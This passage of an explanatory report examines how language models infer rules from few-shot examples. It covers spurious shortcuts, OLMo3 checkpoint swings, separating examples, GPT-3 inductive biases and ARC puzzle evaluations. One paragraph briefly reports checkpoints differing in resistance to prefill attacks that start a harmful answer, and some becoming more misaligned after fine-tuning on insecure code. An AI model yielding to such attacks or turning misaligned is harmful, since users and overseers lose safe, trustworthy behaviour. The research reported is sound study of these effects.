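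Training on many tasks with different artificial shortcuts worked better. The transformer then handled animal categories it had never seen, with almost no sign of using the shortcut, and did well on the bird photographs too. It still failed when the background signal was very strong. *In-Context Adaptation* (ICLR 2026) likewise reports that transformers trained on next-token prediction tend to follow spurious correlations in new environments.

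By analogy, a model would be less likely to adopt the insurer's phone rule if its pretraining had included many tasks in which the source of a message was a misleading clue. Harutyunyan and colleagues could include tasks with misleading clues because they knew the shortcut in every training example, but nobody has labelled web text that way.

### More training does not settle it

The effect of task diversity also depends on the length of training. Below their diversity threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw small transformers move towards ridge regression early in training and then back towards memorisation. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes the same sequence in a mathematical model simple enough to solve. In that model, a general solution appears first and later gives way to a specialised one, and the general solution lasts longer when the training tasks are more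 diverse.

During pretraining, full-sized language models can switch repeatedly between learning the rule and copying the pattern. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They used OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families whose developers have released the training data and intermediate checkpoints. All the tested checkpoints came from general pretraining, before any instruction tuning.

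In one of their tests, continuing the pattern in the demonstrations gives a different answer from doing the arithmetic. Their illustration uses the demonstrations 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by the question 68 − 60. A model that does the subtraction answers 8, while one that continues the sequence of answers gives 4. The scored version has 32 demonstrations, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives the two answers.

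The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining. At 2.19 trillion it scored 0%, choosing the next number in the sequence on every question. By 2.21 trillion it had recovered to 81.7%. Each interval added only about 1% more training tokens.

Wen and colleagues found similar swings in other tests:

- With flipped labels, checkpoints alternated between following the examples and giving the usual label.
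- When every demonstration had the same answer, some checkpoints repeated it and others worked out the new one.
- When the prompt listed about 90 facts about an unnamed historical figure, the 32-billion-weight OLMo3 model identified him around 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards. Its accuracy on further questions about him swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

Induction heads might produce the copied answers, and function vectors might produce the correct ones. But Wen and colleagues inferred the switch from the models' answers and did not trace it to particular heads.

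### Ruling out noise

Several checks make it unlikely that the swings are measurement error. Scores on ten common datasets, including sentiment, maths word problems and general knowledge, stayed stable across the same checkpoints. In most such tests, following the rule and following a familiar pattern lead to the same answer, so a switch between them would not affect the score. The swings also appeared when the researchers measured the difference between the two answers' probabilities, so they do not come from tiny changes in probability switching the model's answer when the two were nearly tied.

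The swings were also more than brief wobbles in training. One more training step barely changed the probabilities, even with an unusually large step size. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The models had been trained on 9 to 90 times as much data as a standard rule recommends for their size, so they were not short of training.

A comparison between datasets suggests that the wording of the examples matters. With flipped labels, scores on two sets of film reviews correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints, although the task was the same. Scores on paraphrased versions of one set correlated much more strongly. Wen and colleagues think this is because the two sets contain different superficial cues. The longer reviews have more words such as "happy" and "sad", and models were more likely to fall back on the usual labels for them. A checkpoint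 that follows the intended rule on one set of examples may therefore not follow it on another set for the same task.

### Size, capacity and data

Larger models did better. In several tests, the 7-billion-weight OLMo3 model copied patterns through most of pretraining, while the 32-billion-weight model more often worked out the answer but sometimes went back to copying. Part of the larger model's advantage comes from extra computation, because it uses more than four times as much to process the same text. When Wen and colleagues compared models at equal training computation, the larger ones had no advantage.

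They conjecture that mechanisms that follow general rules compete for a network's limited capacity with simpler mechanisms it learned earlier. The text in each stretch of pretraining may determine which kind wins.

In a small experiment, the researchers continued training one OLMo3 checkpoint on three selections of pretraining text. With randomly chosen text, the model's score on the sequence test kept swinging. With text from stretches of the original run that had favoured the correct answer, the model kept giving the correct answer, and with text from stretches that had favoured the pattern, it kept following the pattern. This is good evidence that the choice of text matters, though it comes from a single test. It is weaker evidence about competition for capacity, which the experiment did not measure. The result is also puzzling because the developers had shuffled the original data, so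 the stretches should differ only by chance. The researchers do not identify what in the text makes the difference.

### From open base models to commercial ones

The numbers from the regression experiments cannot be applied to commercial language models. A regression task is a list of weights, so researchers can count tasks and measure the angles between them. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a comparable way to divide web text into tasks. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a paper on specialised and general-purpose models, also cautions that these results cover only some of the settings in which in-context learning occurs. Still, the results make it doubtful that more text of a similar kind would be enough for a model to generalise.

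The OLMo3 and Apertus results come from real language models with up to 70 billion weights, but these were base models, and companies mostly sell models that have had further training. To test whether the differences remain after such training, Wen and colleagues took two checkpoints of the larger OLMo3 model, one that had done well across their tests (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that had done badly (at 4.9 trillion). After identical training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one 29.8%. After general post-training on 50,000 examples, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% on resistance to attacks that write the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and the later one 21%. Narrow fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned on unrelated questions and others slightly safer.

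These differences therefore survived modest post-training. Frontier models go through much more of it, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, which the sequence test does not allow. A model that first writes "68 − 60 = 8" is presumably less likely to answer 33, so the swings in OLMo3 cannot be used to estimate how often such models err. Outsiders usually cannot run the comparison on a frontier model, because the company releases the finished model and keeps the earlier checkpoints private. The insurer would see the supplier's benchmark scores, but in OLMo3 scores of that kind stayed level while the model switched from subtracting to counting.

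## What happens when the examples fit more than one rule?

The insurer's six messages fit two rules, one that marks medical emergencies as urgent and one that marks phone transcripts as urgent. More phoned-in emergencies and typed refund requests, even six thousand of them, would not show which rule is intended, because they would fit both.

The Bayesian formula shows why. Suppose the labeller applies the rule correctly 90% of the time. A phoned-in emergency then gets the label URGENT with probability 0.9 under both the intended rule and the phone rule. This example therefore multiplies the odds between the rules by 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, leaving them as they were after pretraining.

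Only a separating example, one that the two rules label differently, can change the odds between them. The typed message about chest pains is one. Its label, URGENT, has probability 0.9 under the intended rule and 0.1 under the phone rule, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by nine.

### How many separating examples are enough

Suppose that pretraining has left the model favouring the phone rule by 20 to 1. One separating example reduces this to 20 / 9, or about 2.2 to 1, so the phone rule is still ahead. Two give 81 / 20, or about 4 to 1 in favour of the intended rule, and three give about 36 to 1. In general, if the prior favours the shortcut by K to 1 and each separating example is r times likelier under the intended rule, the intended rule takes the lead when

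rⁿ > K, or n > log K / log r,

where n is the number of separating examples. Even a prior of 1,000 to 1 would need only four of them.

If one of the insurer's two separating examples is mislabelled, it cancels the other and the odds return to 20 to 1. Real models may not handle conflicting examples as neatly as the formula suggests. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examined prompts in which some demonstrations contradicted the rest, and found that the models' final layers developed strong confidence in both rules. The researchers suspect that a model can represent both rules and still fail to choose the right one.

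Now suppose that the prior odds are 20 to 1 for the intended rule. The model will label the chest-pain message URGENT after seeing only the six ambiguous examples. It learns the format and the available labels from those examples, but its choice of rule comes from pretraining. An insurer that attributes the correct label to its examples may prepare another ambiguous set for a rule that pretraining does not favour.

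Every learner depends on some preference among the rules that fit its examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that many solutions fit any set of data, and that a pretrained network can have entirely different preferences from one trained from scratch.

Ambiguity can also be hard to notice. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) includes a translation task with English–Japanese word pairs that are also correct English–Chinese pairs, such as "university" and 大学. Someone who reads Japanese but not Chinese would think the examples fit only one task. The pair "onion" and 玉ねぎ shows that the target language is Japanese, because Chinese uses a different word.

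### Which features GPT-3 preferred

A real model's preferences have to be measured. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this for two versions of GPT-3, the original (davinci) and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. They ran the experiments in January 2023, so the results describe older models, but the method would work on any model.

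Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, and two features predicted the labels equally well. In one prompt, for example, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The model could be sorting by sentiment or by source. To find out, the researchers tested it on 1,200 texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and measured the share of its answers that matched each feature. The two shares add up to 100%, and 50% means no overall preference. They repeated each test with three random sets of demonstrations.

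On reviews, both models strongly preferred sentiment to most other features. When the alternative was the final punctuation mark (an exclamation mark or a full stop), text-davinci-002 followed sentiment 99.1% of the time and davinci 98.3%. The results were similar when the alternative was the length of the review. The preference was weaker when the alternative was the source of the review, especially in davinci, which followed sentiment only 56.1% of the time, against 92.4% for text-davinci-002.

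The models differed more on tasks that involve a pair of texts. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to use an alternative feature, such as whether the text came from government documents or fiction. It followed the logical relationship in 31.9% of cases on average, compared with 66.1% for text-davinci-002. Question answering showed the same pattern. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. On toxic comments, neither model had a clear overall preference between toxicity and the alternatives, such as the gender or religion the comment mentioned.

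A bias toward sentiment helps most people who label reviews but hinders anyone who wants to sort them by source or length, so Si and colleagues also tried to change it.

### Four attempts to change the preference

The researchers tested each of these changes to the prompt separately:

- **Label words:** they replaced 1 and 0 with words related to the wanted feature, such as "short" and "long". For some features they also added a brief question, such as "Length?".
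- **Instruction:** they described the wanted rule at the start of the prompt.
- **Explanations:** they added a fixed sentence to each demonstration, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1."
- **Separating examples:** they replaced eight of the 16 demonstrations with ones that only the wanted feature fitted.

The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the wanted feature when that feature competed with sentiment. All figures are percentages.

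| Wanted feature | Unchanged prompt | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Separating examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the review | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

Three of the four changes made the model sort by source almost perfectly, but none made it sort reliably by punctuation. Explanations brought its punctuation score to 49.5%, but a model with no overall preference would score the same, so this does not show that the model had learned the punctuation rule.

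The punctuation result falls far short of the ideal calculation. If each separating example were nine times likelier under the punctuation rule, eight of them would multiply the rule's odds by about 43 million. In the experiment, eight examples raised its share of the answers from 0.9% to 2.0%. The model may have given almost no prior weight to sorting reviews by punctuation, or it may have barely detected the punctuation marks. Si and colleagues propose the second kind of explanation for why another feature, the overlap in wording between two texts, was hard to teach. The researchers recorded only the model's top answer, so the experiment may also have missed small changes.

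Separating examples had more effect on the original davinci than on text-davinci-002. They raised davinci's use of punctuation from 1.7% to 26.9% and its use of length from 1.6% to 64.8%, whereas text-davinci-002 reached only 23.9% on length. But davinci hardly responded to instructions, and when told to sort by source, it did so less often than before. Instruction tuning may therefore have made the model better at following a written rule and more resistant to examples that contradict its preferences, which would match Wei and colleagues' findings with flipped labels. However, the two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tuning.

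For text-davinci-002, explanations worked best, adding an average of 33.8 percentage points across all tasks and alternative features. Label words and instructions each added about 24 points, and separating examples added 21. Individual cases could differ widely from these averages. When the wanted feature was the question word ("is" or "does"), label words raised its share from 20.3% to 99.9%, while a full instruction lowered it to 16.5%.

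### People face the same problem

People also have to guess what a few examples are meant to show. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave the same ambiguous tasks to paid volunteers and to language models of the time. Each task was to label sentences X or Y according to one hidden feature, and every sentence had two candidate features. For instance, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location.

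In the first experiment, the prompt contained two labelled sentences that fitted both features, followed by a sentence for which the two features implied different labels. When the instruction didn't say which feature to use, most people and many models scored around 50%, as expected, because nothing in the prompt favoured either feature. But when the feature was negation, as in "The student was not in the hotel lobby", people were right every time without being told. Evidently people, unlike the models, found negation the more natural feature to look for.

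When an instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. Two large models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did nearly as well. The other models, including davinci and smaller models trained with human feedback, did fairly badly. Using a written rule seemed to require both size and training with human feedback.

The second experiment withheld the rule and supplied up to 20 labelled sentences, one at a time. The features varied at random, so each sentence after the first had a 1 in 2 chance of separating them. The chance that six sentences still fit more than one rule was therefore 1 in 32. Tamkin and colleagues compared the models and people with an ideal learner that guesses until the examples identify the rule and then makes no mistakes. All the models fell well short of it, but text-davinci-002 beat the 96 human participants.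 The researchers warn against calling this superhuman, since the participants may have been tired or distracted.

They also found that a model can learn to handle ambiguity. They fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two, whose features it had not seen in training. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002, and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve davinci's performance. As with the bird photographs in Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiments, the training had to include telling two rules apart.

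Another test was closer to a customised service. The prompt showed text-davinci-002 two requests to create online storage for employees, with the correct commands. Both employees had Japanese names, and both commands placed the storage in Japan. When the next employee had a name of another origin, the model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose a different one. It chose a different region much more often for White American names than for Greek or Indian names. When the prompt included one more example with a name from a given group, the model handled that group's other names almost perfectly. The error would be easy to miss because the region is a small part of a long command that otherwise works.

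### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with the same setup on text models from 2025 or 2026. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies text length, one of the features that Si and colleagues examined, and notes that research on prompting had largely ignored it.

The closest recent evidence comes from models that process pictures as well as text. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such models on edited pictures, including one of a peacock with three legs. Models often answer two when asked how many legs are visible. Counting the legs and recalling how many a bird has both give two for an ordinary peacock, but only counting gives three for the edited one.

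The researchers tested five tasks, including counting legs and naming the shapes of road signs. They compared prompts with no demonstrations to prompts with 16 demonstrations, which used a mix of ordinary and edited pictures. For the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion weights, demonstrations raised accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on edited pictures but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. The version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on edited pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The versions with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less.

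In another test, Wang and colleagues gave the 32-billion-weight model no demonstrations but blocked the parts of its image representation that encoded the kind of animal. Its accuracy at counting legs rose by 14.2 points, which is good evidence that prior knowledge of the animal had been causing some of the errors. However, demonstrations could not supply a missing skill, as they did not reliably help models count between 8 and 16 plain shapes. The main comparison was with no demonstrations, so it does not show how much of the gain from demonstrations came from the edited pictures among them.

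Small text models have more trouble with examples that contradict the usual meaning of a label. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested models with 1 to 12 billion weights on flipped labels. After eight flipped demonstrations, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights followed the reversed rule on 52.6% of the film reviews in one dataset, which is about chance. The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment in the normal way, so the demonstrations contradicted an instruction as well as the labels' usual meaning. The paper's headline figure, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because it counts answers that match both the correct label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

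### Choosing a remedy

For most organisations, the natural first step is to write the rule down. The insurer can easily add "Mark a message URGENT if it reports a medical emergency, however it arrived." The first half of that sentence can help even if the insurer has not thought of the phone rule, whereas the insurer can look for examples that separate the rules only once it suspects a particular shortcut. Instructions worked poorly on models without instruction tuning, but commercial assistants now have a great deal of it.

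Some rules are hard to put into words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied about 1,200 concepts. One model labelled texts according to a written description, and a second model tried to reconstruct the description from the labelled texts alone. The researchers then checked whether the reconstruction produced the same labels on new texts. It did so well for concepts that depend on a local pattern, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, but not for others, such as "comic voice". The trend across model sizes suggests that larger models will not fix this. Definitions and explanations helped most with the concepts that could be conveyed. For the rest, the researchers found only limited evidence that examples succeed where descriptions fail, as they had hoped. An insurer can define a medical emergency, but a company may find that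 neither a description nor a handful of examples is enough to get replies in its house style.

Meaningful label words take even less effort to add than an instruction, and the insurer already uses them. URGENT suggests medical emergencies far more strongly than the label 1 does, so the insurer's six messages are probably less ambiguous to a language model than Si and colleagues' prompts were. MEDICAL EMERGENCY would be clearer still. This remedy works only if a word suggests the wanted feature and the model can detect that feature, as the punctuation results show.

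Unlike the wording of a prompt, separating examples can also be used to test the model. The insurer can put two typed emergencies in the prompt and hold back others to check whether the model applies the rule. But these examples are hard to find. In the month described earlier, only five of the 1,000 messages were typed emergencies. If staff picked 50 messages at random to label, they would have about a 23% chance of including at least one.

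A model can help with the search. In Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, a model starts with a few labelled cases, picks the unlabelled ones it is least confident about, and is fine-tuned again once people have labelled them. The researchers tried this on bird photographs like those Harutyunyan and colleagues used, with backgrounds that matched the bird 95% of the time. The pretrained model picked a disproportionate number of the mismatched pictures, and needed only a fifth as many labels as with random selection. The difference was smaller on other datasets, and on Amazon product reviews random selection needed only 1.3 times as many labels. Networks without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and sometimes did worse than with random selection.

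This method works less well when the model already strongly favours a shortcut. At odds of 20 to 1 for the phone rule, an ideal learner would label the typed chest-pain message ROUTINE with 86% confidence, and a typed refund request with 90%. A real model's confidence is noisy enough to hide a four-point difference. At even odds, the ideal learner would be only 50% confident about the chest-pain message, which would be easy to notice.

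Alternatively, the model could ask which rule the insurer means, but it must first notice the ambiguity. Recent tests of this ability mostly involve spotting ambiguous instructions about pictures, such as one that mentions an object the model cannot clearly identify. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026), Qwen3-VL correctly judged whether an instruction was ambiguous 83.3% of the time after seeing a few examples, but it missed 28.4% of the ambiguous ones. A Japanese model, Sarashina2, caught 99.1% of them only because it called nearly everything ambiguous. *CLUE* (2026) reports that Gemma-27B, without fine-tuning, scored 0.699 on one dataset and 0.589 on a real-world one, while a fine-tuned detector scored 0.846 and 0.765. Noticing that labelled messages fit two rules is a different problem, and a model that does well on these tests may do badly at it.

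A model may be unable to state the rule it has inferred. In the 2022 study of people and models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 often could not name the feature they were using, even when they had seen 20 examples and were answering accurately. Today's models are presumably better at this, but even a correct description would need to be checked against the model's answers on cases where the possible rules give different results.

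### When the sensible reading is the wrong one

For ordinary rules, this problem is largely in the past. A current assistant shown the six messages will very probably mark the typed chest pains as urgent, because it has learned what an emergency is and that refunds can wait. Even in 2023, the instruction-tuned model favoured the standard reading in most of Si and colleagues' tests. People rely on the same kind of common sense when they give each other examples.

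But suppose the insurer uses URGENT to mean that a caller is waiting on the line, and a separate team watches the web form for emergencies. The same six messages, with the same labels, also fit this rule. Now a phoned-in refund request should be URGENT, and the typed message about chest pains should not. The model's preference for medical emergencies, which made it look clever before, now produces errors, and nothing in the six examples corrects it. A customer with an unusual rule has to do more to make it clear to a model that is better at guessing what most customers want.

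How much more is uncertain for the largest text models of 2026. The picture experiments are somewhat encouraging because bigger models responded more to demonstrations that contradicted their expectations. The older text experiments suggest that instruction tuning weakens this response. An insurer with the unusual rule should be able to avoid relying on either tendency by renaming the labels CALLER WAITING and NO CALLER, stating the rule in a sentence, and including a phoned-in refund request and a typed emergency among the examples. Any one of those three changes was enough for text-davinci-002 to learn to use the source of a review almost perfectly, and the source of a message is a similarly easy feature to name. All three might fail for a rule based on a feature the model barely detects, as seems to have been the case with punctuation.

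## Does a correct answer show that the model found the intended rule?

Si and colleagues could tell which rule GPT-3 was following because they had built both rules into the examples. With puzzles, researchers can look for unintended rules that nobody built in.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

The best-known puzzles of this kind make up the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, followed by a new grid. The solver must infer the transformation from the pairs and apply it to the new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. The grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30. Chollet built the rules from ideas he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Language models usually receive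 the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, so solving an ARC puzzle requires in-context learning from a handful of demonstrations.

The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, was hard for language models for years. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of the private puzzles, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a different non-public set at its high-effort setting. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the competition, has since released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, it reported that the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2.

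Less than a year later, both sets are nearly solved. In ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to November 20, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 94.2% and 93.8% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these scores, because the foundation reports top scores only on puzzles it has not published, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

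The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games, and GPT-6.2 has scored 100% on it. Scores can depend heavily on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another that preserved its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes cases where these older models completed a level without learning how the game worked. Both scored below 0.5% overall, but a model with a high score could also succeed without learning the rule.

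### Right answers from unintended rules

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. To compare the two, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 160 easier puzzles that Moskvichev and colleagues built in 2023 around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test grids, which Beger and colleagues count as separate tasks, making 480 in total. The human comparison comes from paid volunteers who had solved the same tasks for the 2023 study.

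The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups. Intended rules expressed the designer's idea, unintended rules fitted the demonstrations but missed the idea, and incorrect rules did not fit the demonstrations. When four annotators independently sorted 192 of the rules, pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on average.

In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes. One volunteer and Claude both gave this rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the colour's code number, and removing the first two. o3 proposed removing every shape of the smallest size. The table applies the three rules to two made-up grids. It lists the shapes in each grid from top to bottom, representing each shape by its number of cells.

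| Grid | Intended rule removes | Gemini's rule removes | o3's rule removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration: 3, 8, 7, 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 only |
| Test: 6, 4, 9, 5 | 6 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 4 only |

o3's rule already fails on the demonstration. Gemini's rule fits it, because the top and bottom shapes happen to be the two smallest, and fails only on the test grid. In the real task, Gemini's rule also fitted the demonstrations and produced a wrong grid, so the test exposed it.

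In another task, the test did not expose the unintended rule. The intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occurred least often and return the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule ignores position, but it fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test.

The next table shows which kinds of rule accompanied the right answers. The models received the puzzles as text and had a medium reasoning budget and access to Python. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns divide up the right answers.

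| Solver | Tasks answered correctly | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | No usable rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's and Gemini's right answers therefore came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is the least certain because nearly a fifth of the volunteers' right answers had no rule that the researchers could classify. Leaving those answers out raises the human figure to 9%. If all of them had relied on unintended or incorrect rules, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. People also saw pictures, while the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people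 given digits would start sorting them too.

The same data indicate how well one test grid detects an unintended rule. o3 stated an unintended rule in about 29% of all tasks, and its grid was still correct in 55% of those. The corresponding share of correct grids was 54% for Gemini and 36% for Claude. More test grids would expose some of these rules, but not all. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled its surrounding box least densely. That rule would also have given the right answer on the puzzle's other test grids.

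All of this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the stated rule, and it did in more than 90% of cases. This is good evidence when the rule leads to an unusual wrong grid, as Gemini's did. It is weaker for right answers, because the intended rule would have produced the same grid. A model may also describe its rule badly, as text-davinci-002 often did in Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, so some of the 27% may be poor descriptions of the right idea. The models' choice of rule also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 tasks three times, each model's rule stayed in the same group for only about 55% of the tasks, although the overall proportions hardly changed.

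The same researchers ran another test that does not depend on stated rules. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "#", which leaves the puzzles logically unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public evaluation puzzles fell from an average of 79% to 65% for ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% for ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had made the model rely on the digits, but the experiment was preliminary, with one model and two runs. Niu and colleagues found that models follow patterns less accurately when the tokens are rarer. The same may be true of unusual strings of symbols, which could also explain the drop. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a useful control because it keeps the tokens familiar.

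### Right rules behind wrong answers

Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When Beger and colleagues presented the same tasks as pictures, none of the three models solved more than 6% of them at medium effort without Python. Python helped o3 most, probably because it could analyse the pictures with image-processing code.

| Model (pictures, with Python) | Right grid | Intended rule |
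| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Gemini produced the intended rule four times as often as the right grid. Many errors came from misreading the picture, such as getting the grid size wrong or placing an object slightly off. The researchers found such errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

This happened less often with text, where about 30% of Claude's wrong grids came with the intended rule. Claude's official score on text without Python was 60.2%, but it would have been 72.5% if the researchers had accepted right answers in the wrong format, such as rows separated by commas.

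These failures need different remedies from shortcuts. A model that has found the rule but misreads the input needs better input, and one that formats its answer wrongly may only need its answer read by a program that accepts more formats. More demonstrations would do little to fix either problem.

### One rule, five uses

Someone who has learned a rule should be able to do more with it than answer one question. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) turns this idea into a benchmark of the same name. The model sees the demonstrations from an ARC puzzle and has to use the rule in five ways, each in a separate conversation. The researchers score the answers with programs that generate new examples of each puzzle and check whether a pair of grids follows the rule.

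They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two models with downloadable weights, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. They used the 400 puzzles in the public ARC-AGI-1 training set and a new set of 50, P-ARC, that they wrote by hand. The table gives GPT-5.4's results as percentages.

| Test | What the model must do | ARC-AGI-1 | P-ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary puzzle | Produce the output grid for a new input | 84.2 | 31.0 |
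| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule on many inputs | 73.6 | 14.0 |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule, with no mistakes | 83.8 | 36.0 |
| Generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | 77.2 | 39.0 |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | 84.0 | 34.0 |
| Inversion | Find an input that would lead to a given output | 85.1 | 47.0 |
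| All five uses | Pass every test from Definition to Inversion | 46.6 | 6.0 |

On ARC-AGI-1, models passed all five tests on between 20.6% (MiniMax) and 58.2% (Gemini) of puzzles. Each model's rate was 25 to 52 percentage points below its score on the ordinary puzzle.

Much of this drop is simple arithmetic, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5.4's successes on the five tests were unrelated, its chance of passing all five would be the product of the separate rates:

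0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 ≈ 0.340.

Beger and colleagues call this the independence baseline. At the other extreme, if GPT-5.4 passed the other four tests whenever it passed Definition, the hardest, it would pass all five on 73.6% of puzzles, its pass rate on Definition. It actually passed all five on 46.6%, which is closer to the baseline. All five models beat their baselines by 7 to 19 points, as expected when some puzzles are easier than others. The 25-to-52-point drop therefore does not measure the share of puzzles that a model solved without understanding.

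The researchers checked whether varied tests reveal more failures than repeated ones, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. Giving the model each of the five tests once more exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it took one test five times. This difference came largely from the Generation test, whose results varied most between attempts. Without it, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. The experiment therefore strongly supports testing a model more than once, but only weakly supports varying the form of the test. When the researchers repeated the tests with ten different sets of examples, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

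They also report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. Across the five models on ARC-AGI-1, a correct program agreed with the same model's answer to another test 99.1% of the time when that answer was right, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. The low second figure is expected, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. A better measure of inconsistency is how often a model with a correct program gave wrong answers elsewhere. For GPT-5.4, this happened in 3% of its judgements about pairs, 18% of its invented pairs and 13% of its inversions. These inconsistencies are real, but much less common than the agreement figures suggest. Each test was a separate conversation, so the model may have inferred a different rule the second time.

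The benchmark's comparison of models is more persuasive. Kimi ranked last on the ordinary puzzles, scoring 63.4% against MiniMax's 72.9% and Claude's 87.6%. But it passed all five tests on 38.6% of puzzles, which matched Claude and was nearly twice as many as MiniMax.

### New puzzles, little reasoning and no human scores

Every model scored much lower on P-ARC. Claude, the best model, solved 64% of the ordinary ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but passed all five tests on only 8% of the P-ARC puzzles. The other models did so on 1% to 6%. Familiarity with ARC-AGI-1 probably explains part of the gap, since its puzzles are public and developers have reported training on them, but the team estimates that P-ARC is also harder.

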